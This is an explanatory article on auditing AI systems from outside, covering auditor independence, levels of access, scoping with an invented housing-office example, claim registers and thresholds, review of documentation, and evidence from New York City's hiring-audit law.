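# Auditing AI systems from outside: how to check their objectives, actions and effects

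## What an outside audit is and what it examines

An audit is a structured check of an organisation, process or product against criteria the auditor sets in advance. Over the past dozen years, researchers, consultancies, journalists and public bodies have begun to audit AI systems, including software that screens job applicants, ranks search results, recommends videos or matches faces. An outside audit judges such a system from its documents, behaviour and consequences. The auditor does not read the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, or trace the computations that turn an input into an output.

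Definitions of an AI audit differ mostly in wording, but they disagree on whether an audit must be independent and whether it must aim at accountability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. A company's own staff could carry out such an evaluation. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for DNA-analysis software, quotes a stricter definition by Birhane and colleagues that requires both conditions.

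The other disagreement is over whether an audit should examine a system's effects. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) uses a common definition, taken from Mittelstadt, that covers both the "functionality and impact" of an algorithm. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) emphasises comparing a product's behaviour with clearly articulated expectations, and notes that this does not always account for downstream effects. Under this narrower definition, a system could pass an audit by doing exactly what its developer promised, even if it harms people in the process. But an auditor can also state expectations about effects and check whether the system meets them.

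The definitions all require the auditor to set a criterion before testing. Suppose a city housing office uses an AI system to rank applications for urgent help. A researcher who submits a few hundred made-up applications to see how the system ranks them is exploring. To audit the system, she would first write down a criterion, such as that two applications with the same facts must rank within five places of each other, and then check whether they do.

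### Who the auditor works for

Cen and Alur sort auditors by who hires them. An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit. An external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires, usually under a contract that sets the scope of the work. A third-party auditor is not hired by the organisation, and may be a regulator, a newspaper or a non-profit.

Other sources use these terms differently. Raji and colleagues report an older convention in which a company does a first-party audit of its own products, a customer or someone the customer hires does a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose does a third-party audit. Their example of a third-party audit is the work of Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Cen and Alur would call this auditor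 external. But Raji and colleagues also classify oversight as internal if the auditor has any employment or contractual tie to the company, so under that definition the same engagement is internal.

| Who does the work | Label by who hires the auditor | Label by party |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Internal | First party |
| A firm that the developer hires | External | Third party |
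| A tester whom the developer's customer hires | Third party | Second party |
| A regulator | Third party | Third party |
| A newspaper acting on its own | Third party | By convention, not an audit |

A company may describe an audit as "third-party" on its website even if it chose the auditor, agreed the scope and paid for the work. Anyone judging the auditor's independence should ask about those arrangements rather than rely on the label.

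Whether an audit is an outside audit depends on the evidence it uses, not on who employs the auditor. An employee of the developer who reads the training records, sends test cases through the ordinary interface and counts complaints is auditing from outside the model. A university researcher who has no connection to the developer, but who downloads openly published weights and traces what happens inside them, is not doing an outside audit, because she is examining the model's internals.

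### Objectives, actions and effects

An auditor examines a system's objective, actions and effects separately, because a system can do well on one and badly on another. Checking the objective means finding out what the developer built the system to achieve and whether that matches the stated purpose. Checking its actions means finding out how it treats the people it deals with, whether they know about it, and whether they can refuse or correct it. Checking its effects means finding out how it affects both users and people who never used it.

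*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, the computerised reservation network that American Airlines launched in 1960. Staff at American noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the list, even when it was not the best one, and they chose display criteria that moved American's own flights up the list. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the "competitive raison d'etre" for having built the system. The fault was in the system's objective, and a comparison of how SABRE treated different users might not have revealed it, because two travel agents who typed the same query presumably saw the same list.

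In 2012, YouTube let people mark a video as a "response" to another, which made the recommendation algorithm more likely to show the two in sequence. The feature was meant to encourage conversation between videos and improve recommendations, and it worked as designed. But some uploaders, who earned a share of advertising revenue, began posting videos with their cleavage in the preview image and marking them as responses to popular topical videos. Sandvig and colleagues point out that if enough people did this, YouTube would end up linking news and politics to breasts, even though its designers meant no harm and nobody broke the law. They acknowledge that nobody had studied the actual consequences, so this is an extrapolation. An auditor who examined only the system's aims and mechanics would miss this kind of effect.

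In a more recent case, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups, by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Raji and colleagues observe that even if the claim is true, it does not address how the company obtained its face data, which has led to legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union. Equal accuracy is no remedy for the people in the photographs, most of whom were not Clearview's customers.

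The invented housing office could go wrong in the same three ways. Suppose it announces that its system puts the households in most danger first. The developer may in fact have trained the system to predict something easier to count, such as how quickly staff can rehouse each household. Or the system may have the right target but rank an application lower when the same facts are written in clumsy English. Or the ranking may be sound and even-handed, but the families at the top get flats so far from work and school that they give them up within months. An auditor would want the training records to find the first fault. Matched applications would expose the language problem, and only tenancy records from a year later would show that families had given up their flats.

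### What the auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can get depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow some of their terms from software testing:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. An ordinary user of a search engine or chatbot has this much.
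- **White-box access** opens the whole model: its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output) and its gradients (which show how small changes to the weights or input would change the result). The auditor may also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how people built and deployed the system, including methods, source code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

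Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word.

White-box access does not give an auditor everything the other kinds provide. In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, an auditor can evaluate the training data or the development method only with outside-the-box access, and full control of the weights does not make up for its absence. An auditor who has documents but no access to the system, however, cannot run a single test case. An outside audit combines black-box and outside-the-box access, in whatever proportion the auditor can obtain.

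In practice, outside auditors have usually had limited access. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that voluntary external audits of the leading proprietary systems had, to public knowledge, involved black-box access and a little documentation, such as model cards (developers' summary sheets). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. They want auditors of the most capable systems to see much more, including model internals and a good deal of outside-the-box material (governance records, the allocation of computing power, interviews with staff). Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. People disagree about whether it is ever enough because they disagree about what a system's behaviour can conceal.

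Auditors use two main kinds of evidence, documentary and behavioural, and those who audit effects also use outcome data, such as those tenancy records. Documentary evidence is what the developer or deployer has written about the system and its management. Behavioural evidence is a record of what the system does, either when the auditor supplies the inputs or when real people use it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) gives an example of real use from The Markup, a news organisation that recruited a panel of people to install a browser that collected data about their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Such data are realistic, but it is hard to say what caused a difference between two users because the researcher has not varied anything.

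Cen and Alur prefer behavioural evidence because, they argue, an auditor can attribute it to the system with certainty. A document is the provider's account of the system. But behaviour is hard to judge without a document that specifies how the system is supposed to run. When the ACLU tested Amazon's face recognition product, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU should have used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU had used the default, 80%. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing under actual conditions of use, which seems right, since police forces are likely to keep the default. But it took both the manual and the test to show that Amazon shipped the product with a different setting from the one it recommended.

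Some systems give an auditor little evidence to examine. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines "auditability" as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, and links it to practical requirements such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. If the housing office never recorded which ranking its staff had on screen when they made a decision, an auditor can't reconstruct that ranking later.

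### From housing tests to legal duties

The behavioural side of AI auditing grew out of tests for racial discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, before federal law in the United States protected civil rights in housing and employment, civic groups worked with researchers to document how landlords and employers treated people. This work led to the paired test, in which two people who are alike in every relevant way except race ask the same landlord about the same flat, and the researcher compares the answers. For a study of England published in 1968, William Daniel sent out testers in threes (typically white English, white immigrant and black) to seek housing, jobs and services. In 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development commissioned 3,264 paired tests across 40 metropolitan areas.

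Researchers also ran these tests with written applications, which are easier to match than people and cheaper to send in bulk. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious résumés each. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names. This method gives researchers more control but shows them less of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed the process as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback.

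In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They sketched five designs: read the code, if the company discloses it; ask users what they see; send automated queries; create false accounts that a program operates; or recruit people to act as testers. They doubted that reading code would reveal much, since harmful behaviour may emerge only when an algorithm meets particular data. They preferred recruited testers, partly because US computer-misuse law threatened researchers who used automated tools. They also noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an audit of a search engine examines one company. This makes the audit more like investigative reporting and gives the company a reason to fight back.

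Legal duties came later, although SABRE had already led US regulators to require that airline reservation systems disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked, starting in 1984. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, provides for conformity assessments of high-risk systems, carried out by the provider or, in some cases, by a body that a member state has designated.

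There is no single agreed method for meeting these duties. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model at how the parts of an AI system fit together. Nearly two-thirds proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one, and together they proposed more than 28 different approaches. The review covers one branch of the field, and its literature search dates from late 2024, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still described the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as "nascent".

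AI auditing draws on traditions with different aims and methods, and an AI auditor may borrow from any of them. Financial auditors check a company's statements against its records, for investors who want reassurance. Civic groups sent testers to landlords to expose discrimination. Safety engineers look for faults. Davis and colleagues write that aerospace auditors must be independent, follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and test for a fault at the level where it arises, so a fault in the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft.

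That freedom also helps companies that care more about being able to say they were audited than about being scrutinized. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites research on New York's hiring law suggesting that an audit can meet the legal requirements and still assess bias incompletely. When an audit lends a system credibility it has not earned, this is called "audit washing."

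## Setting the scope: the system, the people affected and the claims to test

An audit can be accurate and still mislead if its scope leaves out the part of the system that fails. So before running any test, the auditor settles where the system begins and ends, whom it affects, how it could harm them, what standard it has to meet, and which results would count as failure.

The example is the invented housing office, which receives 10,000 applications for urgent help a year, all through a web form. A language model, which the developer licenses from a larger company, reads each application and picks out facts such as an eviction date or a threat of violence. The developer's own scoring model, trained on the office's past cases, turns those facts into an urgency score. Each January the office sets a cut-off that the top 20% of applications should clear. Those applicants, about 2,000 a year,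 get a caseworker within 48 hours, and the rest wait in order of score. The office describes the system's purpose as "help first for those in most need". Staff may override the ranking, and applicants may ask for a human.

### Drawing the boundary

In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board, Galdon Clavell (2023) has the auditor draw a map of the model, the system and the process. The model is the trained algorithm. The system is the whole technology around it, including the interface and the data pipelines. The process starts when a piece of work arrives, continues until someone makes a decision, and includes what people then do with that decision. The auditor drafts the map from the documents, and the development team corrects it.

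The housing case involves two models. The system also includes the web form, the prompt (the developer's written instructions to the language model), a database of earlier applications that the software can search, and the screen where staff see the ranking. The process includes the manager who sets the cut-off, the caseworkers, and whoever answers when an applicant asks for a human.

The map should also name who controls each part, because perhaps nobody sees the whole system. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. The software retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. Each component might pass a test on its own, even though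 together they turn a moment of stress into a formal report.

Testing a model apart from its deployment is a common error. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor judges a whole system by one of its parts. One of the forms they describe is "configuration drift", in which the developer changes a prompt, a filter or a data source, and the audit no longer describes the system in use even though the model is the same. If the housing auditor types neatly formatted facts into the scoring model, she won't learn that the language model overlooks an eviction date written as "a week Friday". She should submit her test cases through the web form and record the version of every component on the day of the test.

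Where several companies share a system, the auditor also has to decide how far up the supply chain to go. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, divide the work into three layers:

- **A governance audit** examines the company that makes the language model: its procedures, its risk management and who answers for failures.
- **A model audit** examines the model before anyone adapts it to a use. They suggest testing at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, its truthfulness and how easily someone could extract its training data.
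- **An application audit** examines a product built on the model. It checks that the product's function is lawful and fits the uses the model's maker intended, and then follows its impact on people.

Auditors pass findings between the layers. If a model auditor finds that the model handles dialect badly, the application auditor checks whether the developer allowed for that. The scheme helps divide responsibility and assign each question to a layer where an auditor can answer it. Mökander and colleagues argue, for instance, that an auditor can say little about unjust discrimination at the model level, because what counts as unjust varies with the context and the jurisdiction.

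Auditing each layer also requires different access. An application audit needs only black-box access and public information, but a governance audit needs documents and staff, and a full model audit needs roughly the same access to the model as its developer has. The housing auditor will probably do an application audit, rely on what the language model's maker has published about its limits, and state this in her scope. Neumann and Singh would warn her that such an audit may detect a fault without showing which combination of components produced it. To find that combination, she would need logs from the points where one component's output passes to the next.

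### Listing the people affected

O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, lists stakeholders in a table called the Ethical Matrix, which it adapted from a tool by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. ORCAA explains the method in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* (MIT Sloan Management Review). Each row is a group the system affects, including the people who build and run it. A subgroup with distinct concerns gets its own row. The auditor asks members of each group how the system could fail or help them, and their answers become the columns.

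The auditor then colours the cells red for a grave harm or the breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow for a lesser concern, and green for a benefit that raises no concern. To judge severity, she considers how likely the harm is, how many people it would reach and how badly it would hurt them.

ORCAA's example is Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American non-profit. The association took it down in May 2023 after users posted screenshots of harmful diet advice, including a "safe daily calorie deficit". Such advice could harm people with eating disorders more than other visitors, so ORCAA gives them a separate row in its matrix, with a red cell. The firm believes an audit could have prevented the failure, and it may be right. But it drew the matrix after the failure and imagined the stakeholders' concerns instead of interviewing anyone,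 so the example shows how the method works but doesn't test it.

A small matrix for the housing office might look like this. It is invented too, and a real one would come from interviews.

| | An urgent case ranks too low | The form is hard to use | Decisions come faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in danger | Red: they stay in danger | Yellow: they may leave out key facts | Green |
| Applicants with little English | Red: the software may misread them | Red: they may give up | Green |
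| People in need who never apply | No direct concern | Red: they get no help | Yellow: they fall further behind |
| Caseworkers | Yellow: they have to catch the error | Yellow: they phone for missing facts | Yellow: managers may raise caseloads |
| Night shelters | Yellow: they take in those who wait | Yellow: they help people fill it in | Green |

Auditors easily overlook the people in the third and fifth rows, because they never use the system and do not appear in its logs. An auditor who works from the office's records would find 10,000 applicants and nobody else. ORCAA concedes that finding a representative for every perspective is not feasible, and advises revising the matrix as new groups come forward.

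People can use the matrix without technical knowledge, so it is good for finding harms and deciding which to examine first. It does not help much in identifying their causes.

### Working back from a harm to its causes

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) proposes starting from a system's effects on the world and tracing the chain of causes behind them. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its capabilities (what it could do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access). The chain continues back to the model's internal structure, the training process that produced it, and the data and computing power used in training. People shape the whole chain through security, the design of training and deployment,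 and governance.

Take the first red cell in the matrix. A woman who is hiding from a violent partner waits three weeks for a caseworker. Working back, the auditor would ask:

1. What did the system do? It scored her application just under the cut-off.
2. Why did the score matter so much? The office lets the score alone fix the queue, and the software has no means of asking her a question.
3. Can the system recognise violence in guarded language, and does it usually do so?
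4. What did it learn from? Perhaps staff rarely recorded violence in the past cases.
5. Who chose a cut-off of 20%, and did anyone check how many applicants are in danger?

An outside auditor can pursue all five with documents, test cases and interviews, but she has to skip the link about internal structure.

Sharkey and colleagues designed their framework for extreme risks from the most capable systems and explicitly excluded bias and fairness, so applying it to a housing queue goes beyond its intended use. Working backwards is still useful here, because it keeps an auditor from blaming the model for a decision that a manager made. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend a new audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. If the office later let the software close applications by itself, the old findings would no longer apply, even if the model and its scores stayed the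 same.

### Choosing the standard

An auditor can check the system against the law, the provider's own promises or an ethical norm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of the leading AI companies verify each company's claims and evaluate the company against its own policies, regulation and industry best practice.

Legal requirements carry consequences, but they may be minimal. New York's hiring law explicitly requires only an analysis of disparate impact, meaning whether a tool selects some groups at lower rates than others. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) turned the law into a list of criteria that go beyond this analysis. Eight cover the statistics. Three more require the company to have someone accountable for bias, with defined duties that the person has carried out, and another three require it to have assessed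 the risks. The paper argues that an auditor cannot trust the figures without knowing how carefully the company produced them.

An auditor can test a system against its provider's own promises, a standard the provider cannot easily object to. *SpecEval* (2025) does this for AI companies that publish a specification of how their models should behave. For each statement in the specification, one language model writes prompts that test it, the company's model answers, and a third model judges whether the answer complies.

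But promises can conflict. If the housing office promised priority to "those in most need" on its website and "first come, first served" in a leaflet, no system could keep both promises. The auditor should report the conflict before she tests anything. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for incompatible requirements in a specification before anyone tests a model against it. It also points out that OpenAI updates its specification and its models on separate schedules, and that outsiders do not know which version of the specification a given model was trained on.

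An ethical norm can reach harms that neither the law nor the provider mentions, but the auditor has to make it precise and defend it. Cen and Alur give the example of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. In symbols, for any two people x and x′,

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different the two people are, D measures how differently the system f treats them, and L is a constant that limits how large D can be relative to d. Choosing d is the hard part, because someone has to judge, rather than calculate, whether a fluent letter makes an applicant "different" from one who tells the same story badly.

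The housing auditor uses the office's promises as her main standard and adds one norm, that people with equal need should be treated equally. She should ask separately whether the purpose is legitimate, as part of checking the system's objective.

### Writing claims that can fail

"Help first for those in most need" cannot fail as it stands, because the office could always define need as whatever the score measures. Lam and colleagues require criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence she can actually obtain. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor states something about the system and then asks whether the observed inputs and outputs are strong enough evidence to reject it. The claim register puts both ideas into practice. For the housing office it has five entries:

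| Claim | Test | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The most urgent cases come first | Experienced caseworkers judge a random sample without seeing the scores | Under 80% of the cases they put in the most urgent fifth clear the cut-off |
| 2. The top 20% get a caseworker within 48 hours | Compare application times with records of first contact | More than 5% wait longer |
| 3. The same facts get the same treatment | Submit pairs of applications, one in fluent and one in clumsy English | Only the fluent version clears the cut-off in more than 5% of pairs |
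| 4. Staff can override the ranking | Plant wrongly ranked test cases in the staff queue | Staff correct under 80%, or a correction takes over a day to reach the queue |
| 5. Applicants can ask for a human | Test applicants ask by every route on offer | Under 95% get a person's decision, or their median wait is over a day longer |

An auditor has to choose what to count when setting the scope, while the number of cases each test needs is a statistical question to settle with the tests themselves. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. An auditor who counted everyone on the list as selected would miss the disadvantage of appearing on page four. The third claim therefore refers to the cut-off and not to a difference in scores.

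All five claims concern people who applied. The matrix has a red cell for people who never apply, so the auditor should either write a claim about them or state that her audit leaves them out. One such claim could be that applications from districts with poor internet access have not fallen since the web form was introduced.

### Fixing the thresholds first

The thresholds in the register are judgements about how much harm is tolerable, and they are easier to assess as numbers of people. Among 2,000 of the most urgent households a year, a threshold of 80% allows the system to miss up to 400, although drawing lots would put only 20% of them above the cut-off. A threshold of 90% would halve the number it could miss, but experienced caseworkers disagree, and no system can match all of them. The office and the people affected should have a say in setting the threshold.

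Some thresholds already exist. In hiring, US regulators use the four-fifths rule of thumb, which says that the lowest group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Under the same rule, if the group with the highest rate had 25% of its applications clear the housing cut-off, every other group would need at least 20%.

Colorado's insurance regulator, with help from ORCAA, drafted a rule requiring life insurers to investigate further if approval rates differed between races by more than five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if there were no real one.) The five-point threshold screens out trivial gaps, which become statistically significant in a large enough sample, and the significance test screens out chance differences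 in small samples. The draft let insurers control for factors such as age and tobacco use. Deciding which factors are legitimate is a question of ethics and policy rather than mathematics, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

The auditor has to settle all this before she sees any results, because someone who chooses the measure afterwards can usually find a flattering one. Suppose a system is biased and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If the provider runs five independent tests, the chance that at least one misses the bias is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the provider can publish that one. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) names this practice and shows with synthetic data that statistical noise alone can make it possible.

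One remedy it proposes is pre-registration, which psychologists and other scientists use against the same temptation. Researchers publicly record their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. An auditor can do the same by dating the register, leaving a copy with someone outside the office, and logging each later change with the reason for it. She may well need to make changes, for instance if the override test turns out to put real applicants at risk.

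## Auditing the documents

After recording her claims and thresholds, the housing auditor asks the office and the developer for their documents. She reads them before she tests anything, because she needs to know which version of the system is running, what the office has promised and which faults the developer already knows about. She can't test everything, and a vague or contradictory passage is often a good hint about where to start testing.

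### What to request

A dated document can prove what an organisation knew or promised at a particular time, which no test of the system can do. The auditor should therefore ask for the dated originals, not a summary prepared for her. Her list for the housing office might look like this.

| Document | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | What the office promised the public, and when | What the developer trained the system to predict |
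| System card (the developer's summary of the system, its uses and its limits) | Which weaknesses the developer knew about | Weaknesses that nobody looked for |
| Test results | How one version did on one set of cases | How the current version treats real applicants |
| Impact assessment | Which harms the office foresaw, and whom it consulted | Whether those harms happened |
| Change log | Which version was running on a given day | Changes that nobody wrote down |
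| Complaints | That people reported a problem, and how long the office took to answer | How many people had the problem and kept quiet |
| Contracts | Who has to fix faults and hand over logs | Whether anyone enforces the clause |

Contracts matter because the organisation that uses a system often can't answer questions about it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, notes that most employers lease their tools, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's training data. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers to require vendors by contract to support audits and give notice of changes. If the housing office's contract has no such clause, its auditor may have to report that the office had no right to the test results she asked for.

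She should also save her own copy of anything on a public web page. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the reports that employers had posted under the New York law. They noticed that employers or auditors would overwrite the old report by posting the new year's at the same address. One report disappeared before the team had verified its figures, so they had to leave it out of their data.

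### How to read a document

The auditor asks whether each document exists, is specific, agrees with the others, and can be checked against the system's behaviour. Suppose the housing developer's system card includes the sentence "We tested the system for fairness across languages."

1. Is it there? She asks for the test report. If none arrives, she asks the developer to state in writing whether one exists, because "we never wrote one" and "we won't show you" are different findings.
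2. Is it specific? The report should name the languages, the number of applications, the version of the system and the measure of fairness. "Across languages" could mean ten applications in Spanish.
3. Does it agree with the other documents? The report carries a January date, but according to the change log the developer switched to a new language model in March. The test may have been perfectly sound, but the office no longer uses the system that the developer tested.
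4. Can she check it against behaviour? If the claim is true, two applications with the same facts should get similar scores whichever language the applicant writes in, and she can submit such pairs through the web form. Had the developer written only "we take fairness seriously", she would have nothing to test.

### What model makers disclose

To check the language model, the housing auditor depends on what its maker has published. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish about their foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Each indicator comes with notes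 on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. An auditor could copy this format for her own requests.

Seven of the companies reported on themselves. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

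The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies withdrew, since the researchers also rewrote the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a low score may be partly due to a company not taking part.

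For someone reading test results, the biggest problem is that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well from memory. The housing auditor therefore shouldn't treat a published reading-comprehension score as proof that the model can read an application.

### What companies promise about safety

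A company can publish long documents that commit it to very little. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, checked what these policies bind the companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a reader who disagrees with a grade can see the basis for it.

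Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices already in use.

Many of the low scores come from vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" significant steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". An auditor could not tell a year later whether a company had kept such a promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Some companies had also weakened commitments between versions without explaining why, which is easy to miss when there is no change log.

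The frameworks contain little about who would check each company's decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving an internal audit function. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues describe independent oversight as "largely absent".

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring criteria, which came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-authored the scoring. The criteria apply the standards of industries with decades of practice to a young industry. The researchers graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

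### New York's compulsory hiring audits

New York City offers the best evidence of what happens when a law requires audit documents. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that it requires an annual bias audit of these tools and notices from employers about them.

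The audit must report how often the tool selects people, or scores them above the median, for every sex, every racial or ethnic group and every combination of the two. It must also give each group's impact ratio, which is the group's rate divided by that of the most favoured group. The auditor has to report how many applicants she left out because she didn't know their sex or race, but she may omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The employer then posts a summary on its website. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with a very low one. The audit does not cover age or disability.

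About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance*. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The study could not show whether the roughly 95% of employers without audit reports were breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two employers could use identical software, and only one of them would owe an audit. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have judged it out of scope, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell how many employers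 are breaking the law.

Gerchick and colleagues spent well over a year looking for reports and found 44, which contained 116 audits. They read the audits closely and found simple arithmetic errors in some. In certain tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which the legal definition rules out.

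Other reports had little to do with the employer's hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit can't detect bias in the tool, because the scores didn't come from the tool.

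Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and their ratio would drop to 0.6. If all 50 were women whom the tool advanced, the women's rate would be 63% and the men's ratio would be 0.79, which is also below four-fifths. Under the worst assumption about missing applicants, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The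 researchers accept that this extreme is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Even the published ratios are easy to misread. *Null Compliance* found nearly all of them above 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. The ratios in *Null Compliance* also come from employers that chose to publish, which may well be the ones with good results.

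The city caught little of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also phoned the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Washington Legal Foundation reports that the department had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its intake system was working, so it could infer very little from the low number about how many employers were breaking the law. For the same reason, the housing auditor could file a test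 complaint of her own before she relies on the office's complaints log.

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem of null compliance because the European Commission names the platforms and search engines that must be audited every year. Each one pays for its own audit and must publish the report, so outsiders can tell when one is overdue. Under Article 37, the auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a platform that gets less than "positive" must respond to the auditor's recommendations and justify any it rejects. The Act also sets rules on who can be an auditor, which, as Lam and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act did not do.

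### Pass marks and maturity levels

After reading the documents, an auditor has to grade them. Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor passes a system only if it meets every condition on a public list drawn from a law or standard. They also want auditors to have standardised training and accreditation, and to publish at least part of the result.

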